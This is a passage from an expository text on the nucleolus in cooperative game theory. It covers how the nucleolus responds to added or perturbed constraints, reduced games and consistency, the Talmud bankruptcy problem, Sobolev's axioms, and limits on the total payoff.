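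Some evidence suggests that people find this reasonable. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's. But this evidence is about bargaining without intermediate coalitions.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that both solutions satisfy a weaker form of independence. For instance, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change if a restriction leaves both the solution and every player's best payoff feasible. This weaker property helps little with linear constraints on the triangle of imputations. A linear constraint that keeps all three corners keeps the whole triangle, so any constraint that removes part of the triangle also removes a corner, and with it some player's best payoff.

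In a two-person bargaining problem, the possible agreements and the disagreement point are the only information about how strong each side is. A coalitional game also includes the worth of every coalition, which enters that coalition's excess. Suppose we extended the Kalai–Smorodinsky construction to the 42-unit game using only the triangle of imputations. Each player's best payoff is 42, so everyone would receive 14. This ignores that players 2 and 3 can earn 40 without player 1, who adds only 2 to their total.

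Under the cap x₁ ≤ 20, the same construction gives payoffs in the ratio 20 : 42 : 42. Player 1's payoff falls from 14 to about 8.1, even though the cap allows 14. The nucleolus stays at (4, 14, 24). It already reflects player 1's weak position, and the cap adds no information about that position, because {1, 2} could still earn 20 and {1, 3} could still earn 30.

Independence also removes a reason to lobby. Under the rule based on best payoffs, players 2 and 3 would each gain almost 3 units by persuading a regulator to adopt a seemingly harmless cap of 20. If the nucleolus determines the payoffs, they gain nothing from a cap it already satisfies.

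The objection is stronger when the cap reflects a real weakness in the player's claim, but then the better remedy is to correct the description of the game. If player 1 has no use for more than 20 units, that is also true in smaller coalitions, so the constraint should be coalition-binding. If a court has found that player 1 contributed less than everyone thought, the worths are wrong. Independence is most convincing when the limit comes from a source unrelated to what the coalitions can earn, such as a pay rule or a tax threshold.

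### Independence and ranking

The stronger version of independence has the same form as a condition that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1959 for choices in general. Any rule that picks the best options from one fixed ranking satisfies it, since removing options doesn't change how the remaining ones compare. The nucleolus is such a rule because it ranks divisions by their excess vectors. Nakada and Nakamura show that, conversely, every bargaining solution that satisfies Arrow's condition and certain efficiency and continuity conditions comes from a ranking.

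They also raise a less familiar objection to the condition. Suppose a group chooses both a and b because it cannot say which is better. Then c becomes available, which is better than a but hard to compare with b. Choosing b and c and dropping a seems sensible, but Arrow's condition forbids it, because the group must either keep both a and b or drop both. The nucleolus avoids this problem because any two excess vectors are comparable. Someone who thinks that different coalitions' complaints sometimes cannot be compared would have to reject the lexicographic order.

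Maschler and colleagues treat the axioms behind the nucleolus as social norms that suit only some circumstances. The strongest of these axioms says that points outside the least core should not affect the choice. In their example of the cities, a plan should have no influence on the decision if the decision maker can avoid the highest damage that plan causes. They note that one can replace this axiom with two requirements, choosing only from the least core and satisfying independence.

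The first requirement does not imply the second. Suppose, as in a variant of one of their examples, that a road is one kilometre long and that building causes damage of 1 anywhere on the first half, rising steadily to 2 along the second half. A rule might select only the site at 250 metres when the whole road is available, but every site on the first half when the second half is off limits. Both choices minimise the damage, but removing the worse sites changes the answer, which independence does not allow.

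These norms do not suit the decision makers who would accept a slightly higher maximum to help many other cities. Maschler and colleagues say these decision makers should instead look for a compromise between conflicting aims. A compromise often depends on how much each side could have had, in which case options that nobody chooses affect the outcome, as they do in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The norms also do not suit a politician who faces re-election, because damage that is small for each person may still anger many voters.

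### Choosing the feasible set in an application

Most applications adopt the set of imputations without discussion, but Karaca, Delikaraoglou and colleagues (2019) make the choice deliberately in *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms*. They study how areas of the European electricity market could share the savings from exchanging reserves, which are generating capacity kept ready in case supply or demand differs from the forecast. An area can save nothing alone, so individual rationality means that no area may lose from taking part.

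Their paper defines the nucleolus for any set of divisions and compares two sets, one with every division of the total saving and one with only those in which no area loses. They choose the first because the resulting nucleolus, called the prenucleolus, exists in every game and always lies in the least core of that larger set. The second set is empty if the total saving is negative.

Exchanging reserves lowers the expected cost, but it can raise the actual cost when the wind differs from the forecast, so the saving can be negative in one of the two games. If the areas divide the expected saving, adding an area to a coalition never lowers the coalition's expected saving, so the prenucleolus gives no area a loss and the choice of set makes no difference. If the areas divide the actual saving, independence implies that the two sets lead to the same division exactly when the prenucleolus makes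 no area pay.

*A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* uses the usual set of imputations. Every game in its model has a non-empty core, so the prenucleolus is an imputation, and using the larger set of preimputations would have given the same payoffs.

Karaca and colleagues do not recommend the nucleolus for their own problem, partly because it is slow to compute. They add, citing Maschler and colleagues, that lexicographic minimisation may not suit every application and can be hard to grasp. They mention as an alternative a 1982 proposal to share a water project's benefits according to each area's population and demand.

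Their own rule starts from a benchmark that a regulator considers fair, such as the amount by which each area raises the total saving. It then selects the closest division in the core, or in the least core if the core is empty. If the benchmark stays fixed, this rule also satisfies independence, because a selected division that is still feasible under a new constraint still has an acceptable largest excess, and no remaining division is closer to the benchmark. Independence is therefore a reason to prefer the nucleolus to rules based on best possible payoffs, but not to every other rule that chooses from the core.

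## Small changes in the constraints: gradual movement and jumps

The numbers in a constraint are often estimates. For a linear constraint a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ ≤ b, changing b shifts the boundary line in the triangle of imputations parallel to itself, while changing a coefficient usually tilts it. The nucleolus moves only slightly when the shift is small, but even a small tilt can transfer one player's entire payoff to another.

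### Changing what a coalition can earn

According to Könemann and Toth's *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020), Schmeidler proved in his original paper that the nucleolus over the imputation set is a continuous function of the coalitions' worths. A small enough error in the worths therefore causes only a small error in the payoffs. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1971 that the nucleolus is also piecewise linear, so the payoffs follow linear formulas that change only at certain values of the worths.

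Suppose that the worth of {1, 2} in the 42-unit game, originally 20, can be anything from 0 to 42. Writing w for this worth, the nucleolus is as follows:

| w = v(12) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| 1 to 11 | 1 | (11 + w)/2 | (71 − w)/2 |
| 11 to 42 | (w − 8)/3 | (w + 22)/3 | (112 − 2w)/3 |

Each formula comes from coalitions that have equal excesses. When w is above 11, the three pairs share the largest excess. Setting their excesses equal gives two linear equations, and the total of 42 gives a third, so each payoff is a linear function of w. As w falls to 11, the largest excess falls to −1, and the excess of {1} rises to the same level. Below 11, {1} and {2, 3} share the largest excess, which fixes player 1's payoff at 1. Both formulas apply at w = 11, and they give the same payoffs, (1, 11, 30), because a game has only one nucleolus.

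The same reasoning works in larger games. There are finitely many ways to sort the coalitions into groups with equal excesses, and each gives one linear formula. *On the regions of linearity for the nucleolus and their computation* uses balanced collections to compute the regions where a single formula applies.

The payoffs can be very sensitive to errors in the worths. In the table, an error of 1 in w changes no payoff by more than ⅔, but in the games that Ebert and Ellerbrock constructed, the effect of an error grows exponentially with the number of players. The nucleolus is continuous in those games too, but computing it accurately would require extremely precise worths.

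### Shifting a bound

In the 6-unit game, suppose that player 3 must receive at least δ. The excess of {1, 2} equals x₃, so player 3 receives exactly δ, and players 1 and 2 share the rest equally. The nucleolus is

(3 − δ/2, 3 − δ/2, δ),

which moves steadily from (3, 3, 0) to (0, 0, 6) as δ rises from 0 to 6. Above 6, no imputation satisfies the constraint.

Most published continuity results concern changes in the game rather than in an added constraint. *Continuity properties of solution concepts for cooperative games* (1987) surveys them and adds new ones for the kernel and the least core, among others. Fragnelli, Patrone and Torre prove that the nucleolus is well-posed, which means roughly that any division whose excess vector is close to the best one is also close to the nucleolus. Their result applies to a fixed set of divisions. The arguments below about changing constraints are derived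 here from theorems about linear inequalities and linear programs.

To prove that the nucleolus is continuous in the bounds, let sₖ(x) be the sum of the k largest excesses at x. If two excess vectors first differ in position k, their sums also first differ at sₖ, and in the same direction. Minimizing the excess vector lexicographically is therefore the same as minimizing s₁, then s₂ among the remaining divisions, and so on. Round k is a linear program:

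minimise t

subject to Σ (v(S) − x(S)) ≤ t, summed over the coalitions S in T, for every set T of k coalitions,

sⱼ(x) ≤ mⱼ for every earlier round j, and x ∈ X,

where mⱼ is the minimum from round j. Each condition sⱼ(x) ≤ mⱼ also stands for a list of linear inequalities, one for each set of j coalitions.

In the inequality for a set T, the coefficient of xᵢ is minus the number of coalitions in T that contain player i. The worths, the bounds and the minima from earlier rounds appear only as constants, which we can move to the right-hand side.

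*Lipschitz Continuity of Solutions of Linear Inequalities, Programs and Complementarity Problems* (Mangasarian and Shiau, 1985) proves that if only the right-hand side of a linear program changes, and both the old and new programs have solutions, then each old solution has a new solution within a constant times the change. The constant depends only on the coefficients of the constraints. A small change in the bounds therefore changes m₁ only slightly. The second round then has a slightly different right-hand side, so m₂ also changes only slightly, and the same holds for each later round. Only the nucleolus is left after the last round, so it too moves by at most a fixed multiple of the original change.

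The proof covers changes in several bounds and worths at once, as long as the constraints remain consistent. It also shows that the nucleolus is piecewise linear in the bounds, because the minimum of a linear program is piecewise linear in its right-hand side. As player 1's floor rose in the earlier 42-unit example, the set of players whose payoffs fell to offset the increase changed when the floor reached 20 and 30, but no payoff jumped.

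These programs are useful for the proof because they have the same rows for every game with the same number of players. They are too large to be useful for computation, since with five players the last one has more than a billion rows. The usual sequence of linear programs is far smaller, but it leaves out coalitions whose totals are already fixed, and the set of these coalitions can change with the data.

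### Tilting a constraint

Now suppose that player 3 in the 6-unit game must receive at least a fraction δ of player 1's payoff:

x₃ ≥ δx₁.

At δ = 0 the constraint is x₃ ≥ 0, which every imputation satisfies, so the nucleolus is (3, 3, 0). For every δ above 0, however small, the nucleolus is (0, 6, 0).

At δ = 0.01, the constraint excludes only about 1 per cent of all imputations, a thin triangle with corners (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and about (5.94, 0, 0.06). Moving at most 0.06 units from player 1 to player 3 is enough to make any excluded division acceptable. As δ changes, the constraint's boundary rotates about the corner (0, 6, 0).

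The sliver nevertheless contains almost all of the least core, the set of divisions with x₃ = 0, where the largest excess is at its minimum of 0. Without the constraint, the second linear program maximizes the lower of x₁ and x₂ over these divisions, which protects player 1.

With the constraint, the minimum is still 0, and reaching it still requires x₃ = 0. But x₃ = 0 now requires x₁ = 0, so the only division left is (0, 6, 0), and the second program can no longer protect player 1.

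At δ = 0.01, one can compare this division with the permitted division that treats players 1 and 2 equally and gives player 3 the required 1 per cent:

| Division | Permitted at δ = 0.01? | Excess vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | No | (0, 0, −3, −3, −3, −3) |
| (2.985, 2.985, 0.030) | Yes | (0.030, −0.030, −2.985, −2.985, −3.015, −3.015) |
| (0, 6, 0) | Yes | (0, 0, 0, 0, −6, −6) |

The last row is lexicographically better because 0 is less than 0.030. Eliminating the complaint of 0.03 for coalition {1, 2} reduces player 1's payoff by almost 3 units, even though player 1 belongs to that coalition. Player 3 doesn't benefit either, although the constraint seems designed to help this player. It guarantees player 3 only a share of player 1's payoff, and that share is zero when player 1 receives nothing.

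Kohlberg's test also shows why the jump happens at δ = 0. At (0, 6, 0), the coalitions {1, 2}, {3}, {1} and {1, 3} all have the largest excess, 0. Only {1, 2} contains player 2, so it must have weight 1, which brings player 1's sum to 1 before {1} and {1, 3} are counted. The tilted constraint is tight, so it can help balance the collection. With weight μ, it adds μ to player 3's sum and subtracts δμ from player 1's, so the weights of {1} and {1, 3} must add up to δμ. Since μ can be at most 1, this total is at most δ. Both weights can be positive for every δ above 0, but at δ = 0 they must be zero, and (0, 6, 0) fails the test.

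Mangasarian and Shiau give an even simpler example of a jump. They maximise (1 + δ)x₁ + x₂ over non-negative x₁ and x₂ whose sum is at most 1. The solution is (1, 0) if δ is positive and (0, 1) if δ is negative. Their theorem doesn't apply because δ changes a coefficient of the objective. The tilted constraint has a similar effect. Where it holds with equality, the excess of {1, 2} is δx₁, so player 1's payoff doesn't affect the first program's objective when δ = 0, but lowering it improves the objective when δ is positive.

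*Lipschitz upper semicontinuity of linear inequality systems under full perturbations* (Camacho, Cánovas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of change for general systems of linear inequalities. If only the bounds change, one constant limits how far the feasible set can move, whatever the bounds are. No such constant exists if the coefficients may change as well, but a weaker guarantee holds when the original feasible set is bounded. Every point of the slightly changed set then lies close to the original set, though some original points may have no new point nearby.

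In the 6-unit game, for example, the least core after the tilt contains only (0, 6, 0). This point also belonged to the old least core, so the guarantee holds, but (3, 3, 0) is now far from the least core.

### When a jump is impossible

The jump required a least core with more than one point, so that the tilt could change which of them survived the first round. If the feasible set is bounded and its least core is a single point, a slight change in the feasible set cannot make the nucleolus jump. A change is slight if every division in either the old or the new set is close to some division in the other.

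To prove this, let x be the only point in the old least core, and consider a sequence of feasible sets that converges to the old one. Each set contains a division yₘ close to x, with yₘ converging to x, and the set's nucleolus xₘ has a largest excess no higher than that of yₘ. Since the largest excess is continuous, any limit point of the sequence xₘ has a largest excess no higher than that of x. The limit point also belongs to the old set, where only x has a largest excess that low, so it is x. Because the sets are bounded, xₘ converges to x.

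The proof doesn't require linear constraints, but it does require every point in each feasible set to be close to some point in the other. Suppose that the constraints of the 6-unit game already include x₃ ≤ 0, so that only the segment from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0) is feasible. Adding x₃ ≥ δx₁ then leaves only the point (0, 6, 0), however small δ > 0 is. For linear inequalities on a bounded set, a small change cannot shrink the feasible set so abruptly if some division of the total satisfies all of them strictly.

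The 42-unit game meets the condition because (4, 14, 24) is the only division with a largest excess of 2. If a new constraint still permits a division whose largest excess is 2 + η, then at the new nucleolus x₁ is at most 4 + η, x₂ is at most 14 + η and x₃ is at most 24 + η. Since the payoffs add up to 42, none of them can fall by more than 2η.

The condition also holds under the earlier cap x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6, where the nucleolus was about (5.33, 15.33, 21.33). If a regulator changes the cap to x₃ − 1.01x₂ ≤ 6, the nucleolus moves to about (5.28, 15.28, 21.44), and player 3 gains about a tenth of a unit.

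Some tilts don't make the nucleolus jump, even when the least core is large. In the 6-unit game, the total is fixed, so requiring x₃ ≥ δ(x₁ + x₂) is the same as requiring x₃ ≥ 6δ/(1 + δ). Player 3 gets exactly this minimum, and players 1 and 2 share the rest equally. A slight tilt also causes no jump if the constraint is slack at the nucleolus. Dropping the constraint would not change the nucleolus, which still satisfies the tilted version, so by independence it remains the nucleolus.

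### Estimated coefficients

The tilt in the 6-unit game could easily come from a measurement error. Suppose a regulator limits the combined payoff of players 1 and 2 to 6, which has no effect because the total is 6. Player 1 is paid in another currency, so the regulator multiplies this player's payoff by an estimated conversion factor r, whose true value is 1. The rule in practice is then

rx₁ + x₂ ≤ 6.

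Because x₁ + x₂ = 6 − x₃, this is equivalent to x₃ ≥ (r − 1)x₁. An estimate of r = 0.9999 leaves the nucleolus at (3, 3, 0), but an estimate of 1.0001 moves it to (0, 6, 0). If the regulator is equally likely to overestimate and underestimate r, player 1 has an even chance of losing everything, however small the error.

Numerical tolerances in software can hide this problem. Suppose a program ignores constraint violations smaller than one millionth. If r exceeds 1 by one ten-millionth, the program accepts (3, 3, 0), although the exact nucleolus is (0, 6, 0). Two programs with different tolerances could therefore return very different divisions for the same data.

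To check for a possible jump, one can minimize the largest excess, let it rise above that minimum by a small amount η, and compute each player's lowest and highest possible payoffs. This takes two more linear programs per player. In the 42-unit game with η = 0.1, player 1 receives between 3.8 and 4.1. In the 6-unit game the range is from 0 to 6. A wide range does not prove that a jump will occur, but it shows that small excesses could determine large payoffs.

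This check is useful even if the least core is a single point. At δ = 0.01 in the tilted 6-unit game, the least core contains only (0, 6, 0), so a sufficiently small change in δ causes no jump. But an error of 0.01 in δ can cause one, because the true value could be 0. The check reveals this with η = 0.03, since player 1's payoff then ranges from 0 to 3.

Giving the largest complaint a high weight instead of absolute priority does not necessarily prevent jumps, because a rule that minimises a weighted sum can jump too. Sudhölter and Peleg note that, by a result of Kohlberg's from 1972, the prenucleolus itself minimises a weighted Gini index, a weighted sum of the excesses in order of size. Suppose that, while player 1 has less than player 2, a rule lets the complaint of {1, 2} rise by one unit only if this raises player 1's payoff by more than 100 units. In the tilted game, each extra unit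 for player 1 raises the complaint of {1, 2} by δ units. The rule therefore raises player 1's payoff if δ is below 0.01 but not if δ is above it, so the jump occurs at δ = 0.01 instead of at 0.

A tolerance works better in this example. Suppose the players accept any division whose largest excess is at most 0.03 above the minimum, and among these choose the one that maximizes the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At δ = 0.01 players 1 and 2 still receive 2.985 each. Player 1's payoff then falls gradually, to 1.5 at δ = 0.02 and 1 at δ = 0.03. The drawback is that {1, 2} may receive up to 0.03 less than its worth even though a core division exists.

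Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, also trade exact stability for robustness, because games are hard to specify accurately in practice. They study games whose worths come from an optimization problem, and measure how much an allocation changes when the weights in that problem change by one unit. For minimum spanning tree games, where the players share the cost of a network, their algorithm keeps this change below a constant, but guarantees only a 4-approximate core, in which a coalition may pay up to four times what it would pay on its own. For matching games, where players earn money in pairs, the algorithm guarantees each coalition slightly less than half its worth, and the allocation becomes more sensitive as this guarantee gets closer to half.

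If the players can rewrite the constraint, they may not need a different rule. A promise to give player 3 one per cent of player 1's payoff leaves player 1 with nothing. If the players expect player 1 to receive about 3 units, they can promise player 3 a fixed 0.03 units instead. The nucleolus is then (2.985, 2.985, 0.03), and an error in the promised amount changes it only slightly.

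## Fixing some payoffs in advance

Suppose a contract fixes player 1's payoff in the 42-unit game at 4, the amount this player receives under the nucleolus (4, 14, 24). That division satisfies the new constraint, so it remains the nucleolus by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Players 2 and 3 share the remaining 38 units.

A game between players 2 and 3 over these 38 units must specify what each could earn without the other. Either of them could still work with player 1, and player 3 would earn more that way than player 2. Their original individual worths, both 0, leave this out and would suggest an equal split of 19 each.

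### The reduced game

Davis and Maschler defined a smaller game that takes these options into account. Let S be the set of remaining players, R the set of departed players, and x a division that fixes the payoffs of the players in R. The reduced game on S has the worths

w(S) = v(N) − x(R),

w(T) = max { v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q) : Q ⊆ R } for every smaller non-empty coalition T.

The remaining players together get what is left after the departed players receive their fixed payoffs. A smaller coalition T may recruit any group Q of departed players, possibly empty, if it pays them their fixed payoffs. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, stresses that the departed players continue to cooperate and have only stopped bargaining.

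With player 1 fixed at 4, player 2 can earn 0 alone or 20 − 4 = 16 by recruiting player 1, so w(2) = 16. Similarly, w(3) = 30 − 4 = 26. In a two-player game, the prenucleolus gives both players the same excess. Their worths add up to 42, which is 4 more than the 38 they have to divide, so each receives 2 less than their worth. The payoffs are again 14 and 24.

The prenucleolus has a property called consistency. If x is the prenucleolus of a game, whichever players leave, the remaining players' payoffs in x form the prenucleolus of the reduced game. Meinhardt compares consistency to subgame perfection, the requirement in non-cooperative game theory that a plan remain an equilibrium at every later stage.

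In *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus*, Orshan and Sudhölter use Kohlberg's test to prove a similar result. The excess of a coalition T of remaining players in the reduced game is the largest excess of any coalition that T can form with departed players. A transfer among the remaining players that improved the reduced game's excesses would therefore also improve the original game's excesses, which is impossible at the prenucleolus.

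### Why individual rationality can interfere

The reduced game above has no imputations, because players 2 and 3 would need at least 16 + 26 = 42 units and have only 38. It therefore has no nucleolus in the usual sense, only a prenucleolus, even though the two coincide in the original game. If x is in the core, the reduced game always has imputations, because the remaining payoffs are then in its core.

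Switching to the prenucleolus of the reduced game does not always help. In the earlier game with v(N) = 3, v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4 and v(23) = 3, the nucleolus is (2, 1, 0). If player 1 leaves with 2 units, players 2 and 3 share 1 unit, and their reduced worths are 6 and 2. The prenucleolus of this reduced game gives player 2 2.5 units and player 3 −1.5, instead of 1 and 0. Player 3's payoff can fall below 0 because the original game's minimum payoff of 0 no longer applies.

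Snijders fixed this in *Axiomatization of the Nucleolus* (1995) by using a different reduced game. When a single player's worth in the reduced game is higher than that player's current payoff, Snijders's version lowers it to that payoff, as Kleppe, Reijnierse and Sudhölter (2013) explain in *Axiomatizations of symmetrically weighted solutions*. In the example, the worths of players 2 and 3 fall to 1 and 0, so the only imputation gives them 1 and 0.

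### Fixing a payoff at another value

If the contract gives player 1 of the 42-unit game 10 units instead of 4, players 2 and 3 share only 32. Their reduced worths fall to 10 and 20, because either of them must now give player 1 10 units to cooperate. These worths add up to 2 less than 32, so each of them receives 1 more than their worth, and the full division is (10, 11, 21). Players 2 and 3 each lose 3 units. This does not contradict consistency, which applies only when the departed players receive their prenucleolus payoffs.

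The reduced game also explains why only player 3's payoff fell when player 1's floor rose from 20 to 30. Once player 1 must receive more than 20, player 2 does better alone than with player 1, so w(2) stays at 0, while w(3) keeps falling until player 1's payoff reaches 30.

### Bankruptcy in the Talmud

Iñarra and colleagues describe how consistency has been applied to a puzzle in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. If the estate is worth 100, they receive equal shares, and if it is worth 300, each receives half their claim. If it is worth 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, a division that some scholars attributed to a copying error.

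In another passage, two people claim the same garment. Each concedes the part they do not claim, and they split the rest equally. In 1985, Aumann and Maschler proved that only one way of dividing an estate agrees with this rule for every pair of creditors. That division is the nucleolus of the game in which a coalition's worth is whatever remains after the other creditors are paid in full, or 0 if nothing remains.

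For example, when the estate is 200 and the largest creditor receives 75, the other two share 125. The creditor who claims 100 concedes 25 to the other, who claims 200 and concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100 equally, so they receive 50 and 75 respectively. In the reduced game for these two creditors, each one's worth is what the other concedes.

No other division of the 200 passes this test for every pair. If two different divisions passed, some creditor would receive more in the second and another would receive less. That can't happen under the garment rule, because neither member of a pair receives less when the pair has more to share.

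### Freezing coalitions instead of removing players

Maschler and colleagues derive a form of consistency from independence of irrelevant alternatives. They keep all the players but freeze some coalitions by fixing the total each one receives. If the totals come from the nucleolus x, then x satisfies the new equations and is still the nucleolus. The frozen coalitions now have constant excesses, and removing the same numbers from every excess vector does not change how the vectors compare, so ignoring these excesses does not change the nucleolus.

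Unlike Davis and Maschler's version, this one also holds for the nucleolus with individual rationality, because the original floors still apply. In the example where the nucleolus was (2, 1, 0), player 3's floor is still 0 after player 1's payoff is fixed at 2.

To recover the Davis–Maschler game, freeze each departed player as a coalition of one. With x₁ = 4 in the 42-unit game, the excesses of {1} and {2, 3} are constant, and the others are as follows:

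| Coalition | Excess when x₁ = 4 |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 16 − x₂ |
| {2} | −x₂ |
| {1, 3} | 26 − x₃ |
| {3} | −x₃ |

The excess of {2} is always 16 below that of {1, 2}, so it is never the largest remaining excess, and fixing one of the two also fixes the other. Maschler and colleagues prove that one can drop the smaller of two such excesses when the feasible set and the complaints are convex. Dropping the excesses of {2} and {3} leaves 16 − x₂ and 26 − x₃, which are the excesses in the reduced game. This step can fail when units are indivisible, because the smaller excess may break a tie.

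They interpret this to mean that nobody can gain by paying a coalition to withdraw. Suppose player 3 asks {1, 2} to give up its right to complain and promises it the 18 units it already receives. Player 3 still gets 24, and players 1 and 2 still divide their 18 units into 4 and 14.

If {1, 2} gave up its right to complain without getting this promise in return, the nucleolus would become (1, 6, 35), and player 3 would gain 11 units. Players 1 and 2 therefore have good reason to refuse any offer below 18.

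### Sobolev's theorem

In 1975, A. I. Sobolev proved that the prenucleolus is the only rule that selects exactly one division in every TU game and satisfies three axioms:

- **Anonymity.** Renaming the players only renames their payoffs.
- **Covariance.** If every worth is multiplied by a positive number α, and each player i also brings a fixed amount βᵢ to every coalition they join, then each payoff xᵢ becomes αxᵢ + βᵢ. For example, doubling the worths in the 42-unit game and giving player 1 a separate income of 5 changes the payoffs to (13, 28, 48).
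- **Consistency.** The remaining players' payoffs do not change in the Davis–Maschler reduced game.

The theorem assumes an infinite pool of potential players, although each game has finitely many. *The Prenucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* (Orshan, 1993) shows that a weaker axiom can replace anonymity, one requiring only that two players receive the same payoff if swapping them never changes a coalition's worth.

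The axioms lead to the prenucleolus even though none of them refers to the largest complaint. In a two-player game, covariance lets us subtract each player's individual worth. This makes the players interchangeable, so each must receive their own worth plus half of whatever remains. Consistency requires every pair in a larger game to divide its joint payoff this way in its reduced game. With three players, only the prenucleolus meets this requirement.

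With four players, other divisions can pass the test for every pair. Orshan and Sudhölter give an example in which four players sit in a circle. Two neighbours earn 1 together, all four together earn 0, and every other coalition earns −2. Both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) pass. Of these, only (0, 0, 0, 0) satisfies anonymity, because rotating the circle does not change the game, so all four players must receive the same payoff.

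Most games have no such symmetry, but Sobolev found a way to add it. Covariance allows us to shift the game so that its prenucleolus gives everyone 0. Sobolev then constructed a larger game that has the shifted game as a reduced game and in which some symmetry takes any given player to any other. Anonymity gives everyone 0 in the larger game, so by consistency everyone also gets 0 in the shifted game.

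This construction may need many additional players, so the pool must be infinite. Maschler and colleagues report a counterexample by Bezalel Peleg for a pool of four players. In it, a rule can choose a kernel point other than the nucleolus in some four-player games, choose the nucleolus in all other games, and still satisfy Sobolev's axioms.

### How much depends on the reduced game

The best-known alternative to the nucleolus is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average amount they add when the players join in a random order. In the 42-unit game it is (9, 14, 19). It satisfies anonymity and covariance but not consistency in Davis and Maschler's sense. With other definitions of the reduced game, however, it is consistent:

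| Reduced game after player 1 departs with 9 | w(2) | w(3) | Division of the other 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Maschler | 11 | 21 | (11.5, 21.5) |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | 10 | 15 | (14, 19) |
| Sobolev's alternative | 5.5 | 10.5 | (14, 19) |

In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, every coalition includes player 1 and pays this player their Shapley value in the game among the coalition's members. Player 2 therefore pays player 1 half of the 20 units they earn together. Sobolev's alternative keeps the payment at 9 but averages each coalition's worth with and without player 1. When two players remain, this is equivalent to giving each of them, when alone, a 50 per cent chance of having player 1 available. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) lists as an advantage that Sobolev's version does not depend on payoffs in smaller games.

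Consistency therefore supports the prenucleolus only if the Davis–Maschler reduced game describes the situation well. In that game, the worths of two separate coalitions can both depend on the cooperation of the same player. In the 42-unit game, players 2 and 3 each base their claims on recruiting player 1, who cannot work separately with both at once. The definition suits bargaining in which each side may point to its best alternative, but it does not describe what both sides could do at the same time.

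The choice of reduced game also determines how to measure complaints. Kleppe and colleagues prove that if we adjust the reduced game to preserve the largest complaint per member, the same kind of axioms lead to the prenucleolus based on complaints per member. We therefore cannot use Sobolev's theorem to decide whether a large coalition's complaint should count for less per unit.

The other axioms are also open to dispute. Covariance prevents a rule from helping a player who has little separate income. Dropping it would allow an equal split, which is also consistent. Anonymity does not suit a bankruptcy in which the law ranks some creditors ahead of others.

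### Axioms for games with guarantees

Sobolev's theorem does not cover a game with additional payoff constraints. For truncated games, in which some coalitions have guaranteed minimums and others may not complain, Maschler and colleagues use four different axioms:

- If no coalition may complain, the rule selects every feasible division.
- Removing a coalition whose excess is constant does not change the selection.
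- Every selected division lies in the least core.
- A selected division is still selected after some coalitions are frozen at the totals it gives them.

Any division that such a rule selects belongs to the nucleolus. A selected division lies in the least core, where at least one coalition's excess is constant. Fixing the total payoffs of all such coalitions leaves fewer to consider, and the rule must still select the same division. Repeating this step until no coalition is left reproduces the successive minimisation that defines the nucleolus.

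The axioms allow a rule to select nothing in some games. If it must select something and the nucleolus is a single point, it has to select that point.

This theorem needs only one fixed set of players, and it covers the nucleolus, the prenucleolus and versions with guarantees for larger coalitions. Maschler and colleagues nevertheless consider Sobolev's result deeper, because their own third axiom already requires the largest complaint to be as small as possible. Their axioms therefore give no independent argument for that priority, but if one accepts it, the axioms justify applying the same rule after a contract has guaranteed some players a minimum.

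## Changing the total to be divided

Under the constraints considered so far, every permitted division still pays out a total of v(N). A limit on the sum of the payoffs can rule out every division with that total. The independence argument then does not apply, because it requires the old nucleolus to remain permitted.

### A limit on the sum of the payoffs

*Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* gives an example with two players who earn 2 together and 0 alone. The imputations are the pairs of non-negative payoffs that add up to 2, and the nucleolus is (1, 1). The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 excludes all of them, so the feasible set would be empty if payoffs still had to add up to v(N) = 2.

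The paper therefore calls a payoff vector efficient if no other feasible vector gives every player more. Under the limit, the new imputations are the non-negative pairs that add up to 1, and the nucleolus is (½, ½).

The old and new sets of imputations are parallel line segments with no point in common, so a rule that selects imputations cannot select any of the same ones after the total changes. This applies to the core, the kernel and the bargaining set as well as the nucleolus.

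An upper limit on the sum of the payoffs has no effect if it is at least v(N). A limit T below v(N) has the same effect as replacing v(N) with T, provided that the worths of the smaller coalitions stay the same.

This replacement works because every efficient division then has the same total. Suppose instead that each unit paid to player 1 costs the group two units because of a tax, so that the constraint is 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The efficient divisions now run from (0, 2) to (1, 0), and their totals range from 2 down to 1. The nucleolus then depends on whether the excess of the whole group N counts. If only the excesses of the single players count, the nucleolus is (⅔, ⅔). If N's shortfall from 2 also counts, N's excess at an efficient division is 2 − x₁ − x₂ = x₁. This is the largest excess, and minimising it gives (0, 2). The paper avoids this outcome by using a measure of excess, due to Ehud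 Kalai, that is 0 for N at every efficient division.

### Sharing gains and losses in the 42-unit game

Suppose the three players in the 42-unit game divide a total of T, while the pairs can still earn 20, 30 and 40. The excesses of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} are then x₁ + 40 − T, x₂ + 30 − T and x₃ + 20 − T. These excesses add up to 90 − 2T, so the largest is at least 30 − 2T/3. It equals this bound only if all three are equal, which gives

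(T/3 − 10, T/3, T/3 + 10).

This formula gives the nucleolus for every T between 30 and 60. Below 30, it would give player 1 a negative payoff. Above 60, the coalition {1} would have a larger excess than the pairs.

Between these limits, the players share every gain and loss equally. If the total falls from 42 to 36, each player loses 2 units, which is half of player 1's payoff but only a twelfth of player 3's. At a total of 30, player 1 receives nothing.

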